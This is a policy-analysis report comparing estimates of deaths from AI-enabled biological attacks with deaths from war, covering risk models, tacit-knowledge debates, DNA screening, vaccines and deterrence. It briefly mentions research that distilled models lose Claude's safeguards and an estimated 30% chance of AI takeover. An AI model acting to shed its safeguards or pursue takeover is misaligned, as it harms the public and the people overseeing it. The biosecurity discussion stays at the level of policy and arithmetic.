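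The gap may also narrow when developers train their own models on the answers of more advanced ones, a method called distillation. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing this with Claude without permission. Its research suggests that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the copied answers contain little biology, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, so independent tests of these findings would be valuable.

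The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. He compared this with a world where nobody releases such models openly and the closed ones have high-quality safeguards, so the estimate leaves out any deaths that AI would cause even with those safeguards.

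Greenblatt's inputs do not quite produce his total of 100,000 deaths a year. He puts COVID-19's death toll at about 30 million and thinks open release would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would add 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require either an increase of about 0.33 points or an average toll of 100 million. He also says that the largest pandemics could be much deadlier and that one attack might inspire others, which could account for the difference.

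Greenblatt's figure is about eight times Righetti's published estimate of 12,000 added deaths. The gap is smaller if both figures are means, because the means implied by Righetti's ranges differ by about 50,000 deaths. Greenblatt calls his estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many terrorists are at least slightly competent.

Grilo replied that 100,000 deaths would be about 4% of the 2.36 million he expects epidemics to cause in an average year. He said he had little idea whether Greenblatt's estimate was too high or too low. The percentage looks small because the average includes rare pandemics that kill tens of millions. It gives a sense of scale but is not evidence of how likely an attack is.

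Greenblatt nevertheless thinks people worried about larger risks should not campaign against releasing models at this level. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and thinks open-weight models reduce that risk by helping outside researchers and making the public more aware of AI. A commenter objected that safety researchers mostly use small open models, so they could get most of the benefit even if developers did not release the most capable ones. Greenblatt answered that researchers also used larger models and would use them more in future. He also thinks the balance of risks and benefits would change once AI could greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons.

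### Whether practical skill is still a barrier

Greenblatt's estimate assumes that a model can make an amateur capable. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, disputes this. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that written instructions leave out tacit knowledge, and that some of this knowledge belongs to teams and organisations, so no one person can have all of it.

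Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at one institute designed it and sent detailed instructions and samples to a production site in Kazakhstan. The site still needed five years to make it, and succeeded only after the designers came to work alongside the staff. A novice with a chatbot would presumably struggle more than these trained professionals with state support. A novice also could not tell when the chatbot was wrong. Secrecy makes learning harder too, because it limits whom people can ask for help.

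New tools do not necessarily remove the need for expertise. Ouagrham-Gormley's view, as summarised by George Mason University (2024), is that they create problems that take further expertise to solve. Olvera similarly argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentoring, which reading cannot replace.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that people overrate the importance of tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb, and conclude that words can convey much of what such a project requires. They also asked three AI models from 2024 how to make a known virus and judged the guidance accurate, but nobody tested whether a novice could use it.

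Critics also object that many of the cases used to show that tacit knowledge matters date from the 1980s and 1990s. Laboratory methods have become simpler since then, and people can learn some techniques from videos. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that knowledge may seem tacit because people need years of experience to connect many scattered facts, and that a language model can connect them without that experience. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Richard Moulange, writes that people had so far been right to take reassurance from tacit knowledge, but that this reassurance was "crumbling" as of 2025.

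The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests that AI erodes the barrier more gradually, as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) thinks that AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in ways that once required experts, but that it cannot invent a virus from scratch or replace the supplies needed to make one.

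According to Kaelber, about one in a thousand designed proteins worked in 2022, but about half did by 2025. With fewer failures, a small team can now do work that used to take a large one, so the team knowledge that Ouagrham-Gormley describes may matter less at the design stage. Her argument about organisations is stronger for the later stages, where people still have to handle materials and solve problems that differ between laboratories.

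The hand calculation from Righetti's figures depends largely on who is right in this dispute. If AI helps only biology PhDs, and only in the laboratory, it adds about 3,000 expected deaths a year, a tenth of the increase in his full scenario. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right that one person cannot have all the necessary knowledge, even 3,000 may be too high, because the model assumes that one in five PhDs could already make a virus without AI.

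## What defences would prevent, and what would happen without AI

Righetti estimates that AI could add 12,000 expected deaths a year. He left new defences out of the estimate so that officials could use it to judge what those defences would be worth. The estimate is therefore a poor forecast of what will happen.

### The world without AI and the world without the defence

Estimating AI's contribution means comparing outcomes with and without the AI system, keeping everything else the same. For a defence's contribution, only the defence changes. People often merge these two comparisons.

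Righetti's published totals, treated as means, can illustrate both if we add two invented fractions. Suppose safeguards on AI models prevent half of the deaths that AI would add, and better checks on DNA orders then stop half of the remaining attacks, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

| Expected deaths per year | No new defences | New defences |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI capability | 2,000 | 1,000 |
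| With the AI capability | 14,000 | 4,000 |

AI adds 12,000 deaths a year without new defences and 3,000 with them. The defences save 1,000 lives a year in a world without the AI capability and 10,000 in a world with it.

A forecast also needs the probability of each of these four outcomes. If there is a 50% chance that AI reaches this level and, independently, a 60% chance that the defences are in place, the forecast is:

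**(0.3 × 4,000) + (0.2 × 14,000) + (0.3 × 1,000) + (0.2 × 2,000) = 4,700 deaths a year**

This is a third of the 14,000 estimated "before mitigations", but both figures depend on the same assumptions about AI and attackers. The two chances are probably linked, because governments are more likely to act once a danger is obvious, and that would lower the forecast further.

Righetti's estimates "before mitigations" already include some defences. His estimate of the chance of getting past the obstacles outside the laboratory allows for the police and for the DNA checks in place in 2025. His estimate of the chance of an epidemic allows for quarantine. His death tolls come partly from epidemics that doctors fought with vaccines, so subtracting a vaccine's full effect from them would count some of that effect twice. Righetti reports similar confusion in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025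 survey, where many respondents seemed unsure whether to allow for public health measures when judging if a virus would spread.

The world without AI is also hard to describe. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uncertain biological data and the role of tacit knowledge make it difficult to measure uplift or set a credible baseline. The baseline also changes over time, because laboratory methods get easier for reasons unrelated to AI. An analyst who still uses a 2025 baseline in 2030 will wrongly attribute some of that change to AI.

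### Which term each defence changes

| Defence | Term it lowers in Righetti's model | Works against attacks without AI? | Works against natural epidemics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on AI models | Chance of making a virus (L) and of not being stopped (O) | No | No |
| Screening of DNA orders | Chance of not being stopped (O) | Yes | No |
| Deterrence | Share who would try (R) | Yes | No |
| Early detection and protective equipment | Chance of an epidemic (E) and deaths in one (D) | Yes | Yes |
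| Vaccines and treatment | Mainly deaths in an epidemic (D) | Yes | Yes |

Because the model multiplies its terms, the savings from separate defences can't simply be added. Halving the chance of success would cut deaths from 14,000 to 7,000, and so would halving the deaths per epidemic. Together, the two defences would save 10,500 lives. Adding the savings from two studies that each looked at one defence would give 14,000, which is every death in the model.

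Model safeguards are the narrowest defence in the table. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* points out that they are mostly voluntary in the United States. They also lose much of their value once open-weight models catch up. Kaelber doubts that stronger safeguards on chatbots would work as well against biological threats as against cyberattacks, because other kinds of AI matter more for designing biological molecules. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were more hopeful about safeguards combined with screening, but nobody has measured the effect of either on real attackers.

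Detection and protective equipment can stop an outbreak from becoming an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others. If masks and cleaner air prevent half of those infections, each person still infects 1.25 others and the outbreak keeps growing, but more slowly. If they prevent more than 60%, the outbreak shrinks. The benefit of a modest improvement can therefore be small or very large, depending on whether it raises the share of infections prevented above 60%.

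Early detection lets a response start while fewer people are infected. If infections double every week, starting two weeks sooner means dealing with a quarter as many. The Belfer Center finds that health systems often notice a threat only after it has begun to spread, and recommends more monitoring of wastewater and air.

Deterrence is the least certain defence. Guerra's article suggests that the ability to respond quickly to outbreaks may discourage attacks, presumably because an attacker would expect to achieve less. The ability to trace an attack might also discourage states, but investigators are not fully ready to determine who was responsible for the next attack, according to a summary of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's views in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Neither would do much to deter someone who wants to kill indiscriminately and does not mind being caught.

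The choice of defence depends partly on which threat one fears most. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, told Axios in *A convergence of biological risks* that he worries most about an accidental release from a deliberate weapons programme. Chatbot safeguards and DNA screening would do little to prevent that, but vaccines would help whatever the origin of the outbreak. Jha has a financial interest in the subject, having founded a company that aims to detect biological threats.

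### Synthesis screening in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on synthesis screening, the checks DNA suppliers make on orders and customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised.

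The policy replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers vouched for their own compliance. NIST will now test suppliers, and a researcher who breaks the rules can immediately lose federal funding and stay ineligible for up to five years. The requirements take full effect in October 2027, so estimates for 2026 and most of 2027 should not assume they are working.

The bigger gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A lone attacker is unlikely to have federal funding, so most of the benefit depends on suppliers choosing to apply the same checks to everyone. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes they will, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but questions whether NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. A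 later administration could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

Legislation could close the gap. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the bill would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests. By mid-November, neither this bill nor its House counterpart had become law. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next session.

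American rules apply only to the American market, but that market is large. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling there, even without a treaty. She also describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

Good practice matters as much as law. In October 2025 researchers reported a flaw in the software that suppliers use for screening. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that companies released fixes before the study appeared, and that nobody had shown that the sequences involved were dangerous. Even so, the episode means that a supplier's test result soon goes out of date and that someone has to keep paying for updates.

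*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds such work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of companies screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, a company picked at random would have a 72% chance of stopping it.

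That rate would cut expected deaths in Righetti's AI scenario from 14,000 a year to about 3,900 if it applied to every attack. If only half of would-be attackers needed such an order, the total would be about 9,000. Both figures overstate the benefit of new screening, because the 14,000 already allows for the checks in place in 2025. Attackers would not pick a company at random, either, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep outsiders from learning which suppliers are lax. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but one tool among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

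### Vaccines and the first 100 days

Vaccines are the defence with the best estimates of deaths prevented. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), by Oliver Watson, Gregory Barnsley and colleagues, used a model to estimate that 31.4 million people would have died without vaccines in the year from 8 December 2020, and that vaccines prevented 19.8 million (63%) of those deaths. Health Policy Watch reports these figures in *COVID-19 Vaccines Saved Almost 20 Million Lives in a Year*.

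The figure of 31.4 million is an estimate of how many people would have died without vaccines. If people had not expected a vaccine, they might have stayed at home for longer. Fewer would then have died, and the vaccines' true effect would be smaller than estimated. But the effect is so large that a moderate change in behaviour would not eliminate it.

Most of the deaths prevented, 12.2 million, were in richer countries. Existing vaccines had not reached enough people in low-income countries, where Watson and colleagues estimate that they would have prevented 45% more deaths if every country had vaccinated 20% of its people, and 111% more at 40%. Lead author Watson told journalists that meeting the WHO's targets could have prevented about one in five COVID-19 deaths in those countries, according to CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year*.

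The first COVID-19 vaccinations outside trials came about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Governments and companies have since set a target, the 100 Days Mission, of having a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Barnsley and colleagues modelled how many more COVID-19 deaths would have been averted if that target had been met and countries had imposed the same restrictions as they did. VaccineNation, a vaccine news site, reports their estimate as about 8.33 million, rising to 11.01 million with extra manufacturing capacity and stronger health systems.

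Those figures are about 40% and just over half of the roughly 21 million excess deaths from COVID-19 by early 2023. These proportions are rough because the periods do not match exactly. Low- and middle-income countries account for 4.8 million of the 8.3 million, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), where Barnsley was a research student. He stressed that the mission involves more than speed in the laboratory, and that infrastructure and fair distribution also save lives.

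If meeting the target lowered deaths in an engineered pandemic by the same 40%, the 14,000 expected deaths a year in Righetti's AI scenario would fall to 8,400. But the reduction depends on how fast the disease spreads. An unchecked outbreak that doubles every three weeks grows about 27-fold in 100 days, while one that doubles every week grows about 20,000-fold. A vaccine on day 100 would come after most of the early damage from the faster disease, so masks, distancing and isolation would have to slow the spread until then.

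### Why past pandemics may mislead

Estimates of severity are based on natural pandemics, but an engineered one could be deadlier or milder depending on the attacker's choices. One biological limit on the death toll is that viruses tend to be very lethal or very contagious, but seldom both, as the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina explains in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). Ebola can kill up to 90% of patients yet spreads only through close contact, while measles is extremely contagious and kills far fewer. Jetelina thinks that getting round this trade-off would be very hard but not impossible. The trade-off does not always hold in nature either. Before treatment existed, HIV killed nearly everyone it infected, but it still reached every continent because it took years to kill them.

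An attacker could release a virus more than once, but on Righetti's assumptions this would add little to the chance of starting an epidemic. His 20% estimate for a single release, which is 16% before rounding, mostly reflects doubt about whether the attacker has a suitable virus at all. Repeating an attack with an unsuitable virus achieves nothing, so on his assumptions no number of releases could raise the chance above 20%. If each release instead had an independent 20% chance of starting an epidemic, three releases would have a 49% chance. The greater danger from repeated releases is that several outbreaks at once would stretch the people trying to contain them.

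Historical death tolls also depended on the medicine of the time. Doctors in 1918 had no antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed influenza, no influenza vaccine and no intensive care. The same virus would probably kill a smaller share of patients today, at least where hospitals had enough capacity to treat them. People also avoid crowds when they see neighbours dying, even without government orders.

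Defences can get worse, though. Axios lists a "hollowed-out U.S. public health sector" among the reasons the danger has grown since 2020, while the US health department says the country remains fully equipped. A severity estimate based on the COVID-19 response assumes the next response will be at least as good.

### What AI adds to the defence

AI can help with the early stages of making a medicine. A larger share of designed proteins now work, which should help defenders too, since antibodies and parts of many vaccines are proteins. Kaelber expects biological AI tools to deliver cures before harms. He also argues that the core of any defence against AI-enabled attacks is the ability to counter known viruses. Stockpiles and vaccines made in advance are therefore useful against much of the near-term threat.

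There are early signs of progress in production and surveillance. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures and lowered the cost of making a benchmark protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. The start-up Radical Numerics says its own model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire. A former senior official in the Trump health department told Axios that AI and biotechnology give the United States a better chance against a pandemic than it had in 2020.

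However, design is seldom the slowest step. The Belfer Center notes that any promising drug still has to be tested in animals and people. According to its report, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2012. That is roughly a hundredfold fall, even though the tools for discovering drugs improved enormously over the same period.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a vaccine takes 330 days, with 30 for design, 200 for trials, and 100 for manufacture and the first deliveries. If AI made design ten times as fast, the total would be 303 days. Those 27 days could save many lives in a fast epidemic, but meeting the 100-day target would also require cutting the other stages from 300 days to 97. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, is exploring whether AI and small modular factories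 could speed up manufacture near an outbreak. AI does far less for the refrigerated transport, clinics and public trust that distribution depends on.

### Whether the help to defenders cancels out the help to attackers

Estimates like Righetti's include AI's help to attackers but leave out its help to everyone else. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's contribution to solutions deserves at least as much attention as its contribution to the threat. This is a fair criticism of the arithmetic, because in Righetti's main AI scenario AI doesn't change the chance that an attack causes an epidemic or the number of people an epidemic kills, as if hospitals and vaccine makers had no access to AI.

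The scenario multiplies expected deaths by seven. To offset that increase for attacks alone, better defences would have to cut deaths per epidemic by six-sevenths, from 2.5 million to about 360,000. A 63% cut, as COVID-19 vaccines achieved, would still leave about 5,200 expected deaths a year, compared with the baseline of 2,000.

Natural epidemics change the comparison considerably, because Madhav and colleagues estimate that they cause an expected 2.5 million deaths a year. If AI lowered that toll by half a percent, it would save about 12,500 lives a year, slightly more than the 12,000 deaths added in Righetti's scenario. The means implied by his ranges give about 50,000 added deaths, and AI would have to lower the epidemic toll by 2% to offset those. Counting attacks by states and larger groups would raise the required reduction further. Even so, AI could plausibly save more people from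 disease than it helps lone attackers to kill.

The usual reply is that the harm and the benefit arrive at different times and reach different people. An attacker could use a new model on the day of its release, while defenders need trials, regulatory approval, factories and clinics to supply billions of doses. If AI added 12,000 expected deaths a year from the start but the offsetting benefits took five years to arrive, there would be 60,000 additional expected deaths in the meantime. People in poor countries waited longest for COVID-19 vaccines, and they would probably wait longest for new defences too.

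This reply is persuasive about distribution but overstates the attacker's advantage in speed. Attackers face slow physical work too, and Righetti points out that testing whether a virus spreads between people would put them at high risk of discovery. Some defensive uses of AI, such as better surveillance, also need no clinical trials.

The lives that advanced AI saves should be counted when deciding whether to have it at all. Most of those lives don't affect a decision about safeguards, because researchers would have AI for vaccine design either way. A safeguard's net benefit is the number of deaths it prevents, less whatever is lost when it blocks legitimate research. In the invented example, model safeguards save 6,000 lives a year before any new screening is added, whether AI's medical benefits are large or small.

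## AI-enabled biological deaths set against deaths from war

Righetti's estimate that AI could add 12,000 deaths a year and UCDP's count of 244,600 war deaths in 2025 are both annual death figures, but they measure different things. Righetti's figure is the middle result of a simulation and covers only the deaths AI adds, while UCDP's is a count of people who died from any kind of organised violence.

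### The estimates in common units

All the figures below are deaths per year worldwide.

| Estimate | Deaths per year | Basis | Type of figure | Total or added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War in 2025 (Uppsala University) | 244,600 | Recorded | One year's count | Total |
| War, 1900–2000 (Grilo) | 3.8 million | Recorded, corrected for gaps | Mean | Total |
| The same without the world wars | About 550,000 | Recorded, corrected for gaps | Mean | Total |
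| Epidemics, 1900–2023 (Grilo) | 2.3 million | Recorded, corrected for gaps | Mean | Total |
| Respiratory pandemics (Madhav and colleagues) | 2.5 million | Modelled | Mean | Total |
| Lone wolves, baseline (Righetti) | 2,000 | Modelled from judgements | Median | Total |
| Lone wolves, AI helps with laboratory work and planning (Righetti) | 14,000 | Modelled from judgements | Median | Total, of which AI adds 12,000 |
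| Lone wolves, AI also helps find new viruses (Righetti) | 52,000 | Modelled from judgements | Median | Total, of which AI adds 50,000 |
| Open-weight models that help amateurs (Greenblatt) | 100,000 | Judged | Mean | Added |
| Engineered pathogen kills a tenth of humanity, superforecasters | At least 82,000 | Judged | From a median probability | Total |
| The same, biorisk experts | At least 310,000 | Judged | From a median probability | Total |

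The last two rows come from the 2022 forecasting tournament. They cover engineered pathogens of every kind, whether or not AI played a part.

Among the estimates for engineered or AI-enabled attacks, only the biorisk experts' figure is higher than the war count for 2025. But Righetti's figures are medians, while the war averages beside them are means. If his results follow a lognormal curve, his ranges imply means of about 8,000 deaths a year at the baseline, 58,000 with AI help in laboratory work and planning, and 210,000 if AI also helps find new viruses. Using the slightly wider range in his summary raises the last figure to 245,000, while multiplying his central values gives 206,000. By these estimates of the mean, his most severe scenario would kill about as many people a year as war did in 2025.

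### How likely an epidemic would have to be

Another way to compare the two is to ask how often an engineered epidemic would have to happen to kill as many people as war:

**Break-even chance per year = (war deaths per year) ÷ (mean deaths per epidemic)**

If war kills 200,000 people a year and an epidemic kills 2.5 million, the two cause the same average number of deaths per year when the chance of an epidemic is 8% a year (200,000 ÷ 2,500,000), or one every twelve or thirteen years.

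| War deaths per year | Epidemic kills 2.5 million | Epidemic kills 100 million | Epidemic kills 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (round figure) | 8% | 0.2% | 0.025% |
| 244,600 (2025) | 9.8% | 0.24% | 0.031% |
| 550,000 (1900–2000 without the world wars) | 22% | 0.55% | 0.069% |
| 3.83 million (1900–2000) | 1.5 epidemics a year | 3.8% | 0.48% |

Righetti puts the yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic at 1.0% when AI helps with laboratory work and planning, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. His average epidemic kills 2.5 million people, so the first column of percentages applies. His central estimate is about a tenth of the 9.8% needed to match war in 2025. At 13%, epidemics would kill an average of 325,000 people a year, more than war did in 2025. That is still below the average yearly toll of war in the twentieth century, even when the world wars are excluded.

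His 1.0% is the yearly chance of any epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, and he expects most of them to kill far fewer than 100 million. On a lognormal curve fitted to his range, only about one in 2,000 would kill that many. The yearly chance of an epidemic that large would then be about 5 in a million, more than 400 times too low to match deaths from war in 2025. Comparing his 1.0% with the 100-million column would therefore wrongly suggest that engineered epidemics are four times as deadly as war.

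The gap is much smaller if AI also helps find new viruses. For that scenario, Righetti raises the yearly chance of an epidemic to 1.3% and the upper limit of his 90% range for deaths to 100 million. One epidemic in 20 would exceed that limit, which gives a yearly chance of 0.065%, about a quarter of break-even. Those epidemics would account for at least 65,000 expected deaths a year. That is more than the 52,000 he publishes for the whole scenario, because his figure uses a median, which doesn't reflect how large the worst epidemics could be.

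The tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance by 2100 of an epidemic that kills 800 million people, a tenth of humanity. That is about 0.01% a year, a third of the chance needed for expected deaths to match deaths from war in 2025. The biorisk experts gave a 3% chance, or about 0.04% a year, which is slightly more than needed. Engineered pathogens therefore rank above current wars by the experts' estimate and below them by the superforecasters'.

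### Quiet years and terrible ones

In Righetti's main AI scenario, about 99 years in 100 would pass without a lone-wolf epidemic, but war kills people every year. A comparison of typical years will therefore show more deaths from war, however deadly engineered epidemics are.

The comparison between deaths from natural epidemics and deaths from war also depends heavily on the years chosen. Grilo calculated the share of the world's population that died in conflicts each year from 1400 to 2000 and in epidemics each year from 1500 to 2023.

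| Year | Killed by conflicts | Killed by epidemics |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet (10th percentile) | 0.004% | 0.0004% |
| Median | 0.032% | 0.028% |
| Bad (90th percentile) | 0.22% | 0.41% |
| Worst | 0.99% | 10.3% |
| Mean of all years | 0.09% | 0.24% |

War was about eleven times as deadly as epidemics in quiet years, but epidemics were about ten times as deadly as war in the worst years. The median is slightly higher for war, while the mean is 2.6 times as high for epidemics. Half of the epidemic mean comes from just 14 of the 524 years, most of them in the sixteenth century.

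The median is higher for war than for epidemics, but the gap is too small to trust. Both series depend on a correction for missing records that Peter Brecke suggested for wars, and he told Grilo it was "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Grilo applied the same correction to epidemics after the epidemiological dataset's lead author did not reply to his questions. The correction also moves the deadliest years of war from the two world wars to the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648.

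Whether war or epidemics have the higher average death toll also depends on the period. In today's terms, war has killed an average of 3.8 million people a year since 1900, and epidemics 2.3 million. If the period starts in 1500, epidemics have the higher average because it includes the sixteenth-century epidemics in the Americas.

The economist Noah Smith doubts that even a nuclear war would bring down civilisation, but thinks an engineered virus could. His rough guess is a 10% chance that AI-enabled bioterrorism will do so. He gives no period for this guess, so it can't be converted into a single figure for deaths per year. If it covered a century and the collapse killed a quarter of humanity, expected deaths would be about 2 million a year. If it covered 20 years, they would be about 10 million a year.

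Either figure is far above Righetti's and Greenblatt's. Smith's ranking of the worst cases doesn't account for how likely either disaster is, so a reader could accept it and still think that war will kill more people on average. Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes a reply from Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses computationally and evaluates AI systems for protein design. Wilke points out that Smith has no such experience. That is a reason to be cautious about Smith's claims on virus design, though it does not refute them.

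Survey respondents have disagreed about Smith's ranking. Participants in the 2008 Oxford conference, who study catastrophes, also thought an engineered pandemic more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, but superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were chosen for their forecasting record, thought nuclear war more likely to do so.

### Which wars and which deaths

BlueDot Impact (2025), an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, lists seven disasters since 1900 that each killed more than 10 million people, in a post on how AI could enable pandemics:

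| Disaster | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 1918 influenza | 50–100 million |
| Second World War | 66 million |
| Great Chinese Famine, 1959–1961 | 36 million |
| HIV/AIDS | 33 million |
| COVID-19 | 27 million |
| Chinese famine, 1906–1907 | 20–25 million |
| First World War | 15 million |

On these figures, the three epidemics killed 110 to 160 million people, and the two world wars killed 81 million. But if the 1918 influenza killed only 17 million people, the lowest estimate, the epidemics killed 77 million, slightly fewer than the wars.

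BlueDot Impact adds that all other wars from 1800 to 2011 killed roughly 9 million combatants. That is about a third of COVID-19's 27 million deaths, but the war figure excludes civilians, while the COVID-19 figure includes everyone the pandemic killed.

The figure for wars probably comes from Project Mars, a dataset of 252 conventional wars over the same period. Our World in Data charts the dataset's death tolls in *Wars ranked by death toll, 1800-2011* and describes them as low estimates of combatants killed in fighting. Voronoi's *Deaths from Conventional Wars (1800–2011)*, a chart based on the same data, gives more than 7 million soldiers killed in the First World War and more than 21 million in the Second. BlueDot's totals are about twice as high for the First World War and about three times as high for the Second, because they include civilians.

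If the same ratios held for the other wars, those wars killed 19 to 28 million people. COVID-19 killed a similar number in about five years. The ratios are only a rough guide because civilians' share of the dead varies greatly from war to war.

The conflicts killed about 37 million combatants in 212 years, or 175,000 a year, if the world wars are included. Without the world wars, the average is about 42,000. Greenblatt's 100,000 added deaths a year would be more than twice the lower average but only a little more than half the higher one. Neither average suits the comparison, because both count only combatants, while Greenblatt's figure covers everyone an epidemic might kill.

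The choice of war figure or kind of biological average can change the result greatly. The table divides four war figures by three of the estimates based on Righetti's scenarios. A ratio above 1 means war kills more people.

| War deaths per year | AI helps with laboratory work and planning, median (14,000) | The same, mean (58,000) | AI also helps find new viruses, mean (210,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
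| 42,000 (combatants since 1800, no world wars) | 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 244,600 (direct deaths, 2025) | 17 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 490,000 (2025, doubled for indirect deaths) | 35 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 3.83 million (all deaths, 1900–2000) | 270 | 66 | 18 |

War could thus be anywhere from one-fifth to 270 times as deadly as AI-enabled attacks by lone wolves. But Righetti's epidemic tolls include civilians, which rules out the first row, and comparing expected deaths requires means, which rules out the first column of results. The remaining ratios run from 1.2 to 66, so war is deadlier in every case. The lower ratios assume that AI can help find new pandemic viruses, which no experiment has yet demonstrated.

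According to PRIO, 2025 was the third-deadliest year since 1989. The war death toll for that year is therefore high for recent decades, but low compared with an average that includes the world wars.

### Recorded deaths and conjectured ones

One objection to the comparison is that wars have killed real people, whereas nobody is known to have died in an AI-enabled biological attack. Listing both figures in one table may make a guess look as reliable as a count.

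However, the count for 2025 is certain only for that year. A government planning next year's spending needs an estimate of future war deaths, which is also a forecast. That forecast is uncertain, since UCDP's count of battle deaths rose fivefold between 2019 and 2022. The long-run average is even less certain, because it depends on Brecke's guesses about missing records and on whether another world war is possible.

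The biological estimates are still much more uncertain than the war estimates. The upper end of Righetti's range for the main AI scenario is about 250 times the lower end. If that range describes his uncertainty correctly and the uncertainty is lognormal, expected deaths in the scenario have about a 6.5% chance of exceeding the 2025 war count. If AI also helps find new viruses, the chance is about 20%. These probabilities are more informative than the ratio of two central estimates, but they depend on Righetti's own judgements. They also assume that AI has reached the abilities in his scenarios and that nobody has added new defences.

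Weak evidence alone is not a reason to lower the mean estimate of biological deaths further, since the true value could also be higher. Lowering it would be reasonable if there is reason to think such estimates tend to be too high. One such reason is that forecasters greatly overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory trial.

### AI could change deaths from war as well

A fair comparison of AI's effects would set the deaths it adds through biological attacks beside the deaths it adds or prevents in war. The biological estimates are meant to isolate what AI adds, but none of the war figures in the first table separates out AI's effect.

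If AI raised the 2025 war toll by only 5%, it would add 12,000 deaths a year, the same number as in Righetti's main scenario. A 41% rise would match Greenblatt's figure of 100,000. Against the twentieth-century average of 3.83 million war deaths a year, the required increases would be 0.3% and 2.6%.

Most of that average comes from two wars, so AI's effect on the chance of another world war could outweigh everything else. If AI raised the yearly chance of a war that kills 70 million people by 1 in 5,800, it would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, and lowering the chance by the same amount would prevent as many. Nobody could detect such a small change from the historical record.

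Whether AI will increase or reduce deaths from war is also uncertain. It might lead commanders to act on a false alarm before anyone has checked it, or make attacks cheap enough for more groups to carry out. It might also help armies avoid hitting civilians, or help governments detect preparations for an attack and negotiate in time. If AI mainly makes war deadlier, the biological estimates alone do not show that biology is where it will do the most harm. If AI makes war less likely, it could reduce violent deaths overall, even with some added risk of epidemics.

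War is already changing for reasons other than AI, which would make AI's share hard to isolate. Uppsala University reports that the number of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the highest since its data begin in 1946. Thirteen conflicts caused at least 1,000 battle-related deaths each in 2025, the most conflicts of that size since 1992. If the chance of a very large war is rising with the number of conflicts between states, the long-run average of war deaths may be a better guide to the near future than a single year's count.

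### Biological weapons used in war

Some deaths could count in both categories, because states might use biological weapons in a war. BlueDot Impact notes that the Soviet Union, Japan and the United States all had major biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, and that many people suspect Russia, North Korea and China of running programmes today.

Most of the estimates discussed here overlap little with deaths from war. Righetti counts only lone wolves, and Greenblatt's estimate concerns amateurs. The tournament's figures for engineered pathogens are more likely to overlap, because a catastrophic release during a war could fit both the question about engineered pathogens and one about war.

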